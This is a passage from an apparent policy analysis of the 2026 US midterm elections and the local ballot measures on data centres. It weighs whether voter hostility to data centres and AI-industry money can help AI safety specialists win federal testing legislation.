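Public First's results suggest that candidates' party mattered more than their position on AI. It supported candidates from both parties who favoured safeguards, and all four Democrats won, while four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican it supported lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by the industry group Leading the Future.

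The industry's record is just as hard to interpret. Its network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, backing the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. It was the network's largest spending on a competitive race, and Graham lost. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have hurt Graham, but many Republicans who had no such nickname also lost.

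In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that more people said this about other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and that AI's effect on the results is unclear. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which would have liked to claim a victory, so this caution is fairly convincing.

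If new members of Congress believe that their opponents lost votes because of money from AI companies, they will be less afraid of the industry's next super PAC, whether or not the belief is true.

### Forty of 41 votes against data centres

The local votes on data centres are much clearer evidence of public anger, because people were voting on one subject without party labels. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry lost 40 of them, almost 20 of which were in Ohio, according to Gage. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) gives a count of 45 measures, again with only one result in the industry's favour.

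The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, where voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105. The measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large new developments (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre the town had already approved, and the mayor denied that the vote was simply about data centres.

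People put such measures on the ballot where a project is planned or feared and opponents are organised, so the towns with measures were not a random sample of American towns. But a September poll found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their communities, so the hostility was not confined to those towns.

AI safety specialists did not create this opposition to data centres. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the rejections to anger over utility costs and pollution, and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

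### Does this anger help the experts?

The local campaigners and the specialists want different things from government, although they oppose some of the same companies.

| | Data centre opponents and populists | AI safety specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bills, pollution, jobs and corporate power | Advanced models that could cause a catastrophe |
| Main demands | Limits on construction, and politicians who refuse AI money | Testing, incident reports and power to block unsafe models |
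| Who can act | Mostly local voters and councils | Mostly Congress, state legislatures and agencies |

Limits on data centres could slow the development of advanced AI if enough places adopted them, since companies need enormous computing power to train their models. But a company that cannot build in one town may build in another, or abroad. A construction ban also doesn't require companies to test models trained in existing data centres.

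Leicht predicted that politicians would satisfy a vague demand for AI regulation with policies that do little for safety. A legislator who votes for a pause on new data centres can tell angry constituents that she has stood up to the AI industry, and may then see no need to spend months on the testing bill that experts want.

Supporters of a coalition think it can lead people towards that agenda instead. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of companies' unaccountable power. Sherman talks of taking "side roads" to reach the public on extinction. Some evidence supports them. Public opposition helped to save state AI laws from the 2025 moratorium, including laws that specialists had helped to write. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support. Having allies in office has predicted lobbying success better than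 money has.

An alliance also has a drawback for people whose influence depends on being accurate. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* advises advocates to be less eager to correct people's claims about data centres, because doing so makes them sound as if they are calling the public stupid. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, worries that an alliance would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, citing data centres' water use as an example. An expert who stays quiet about a false claim may keep an ally but lose the trust of a legislator who checks it.

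The two camps also want different things from the political parties. Public First wants both parties to adopt AI safety, whereas Gage describes the populists as trying to make Democrats the party that opposes AI money. The parties already differ widely on data centres. Newsweek scored members of Congress on the issue from one (sceptic) to five (booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

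A partisan strategy could work in states that Democrats control, which have passed the main laws on catastrophic risk so far. It is less promising in Washington. Democrats will run Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills for another two years, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A federal testing law will therefore need support from Republicans, whom the populist groups have just spent millions of dollars trying to defeat.

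Public support has not always helped experts. Millions of people backed the nuclear Freeze without getting a law, while European protesters won strict rules on GM crops that most specialists considered unnecessary. The AI specialists seem to need voters who care about the particular bill a legislator is considering, and the midterms did not show whether they have such voters. Once Congress votes on a testing bill, researchers could check whether members from the districts that rejected data centres are more likely to support it than members of the same party from other districts.
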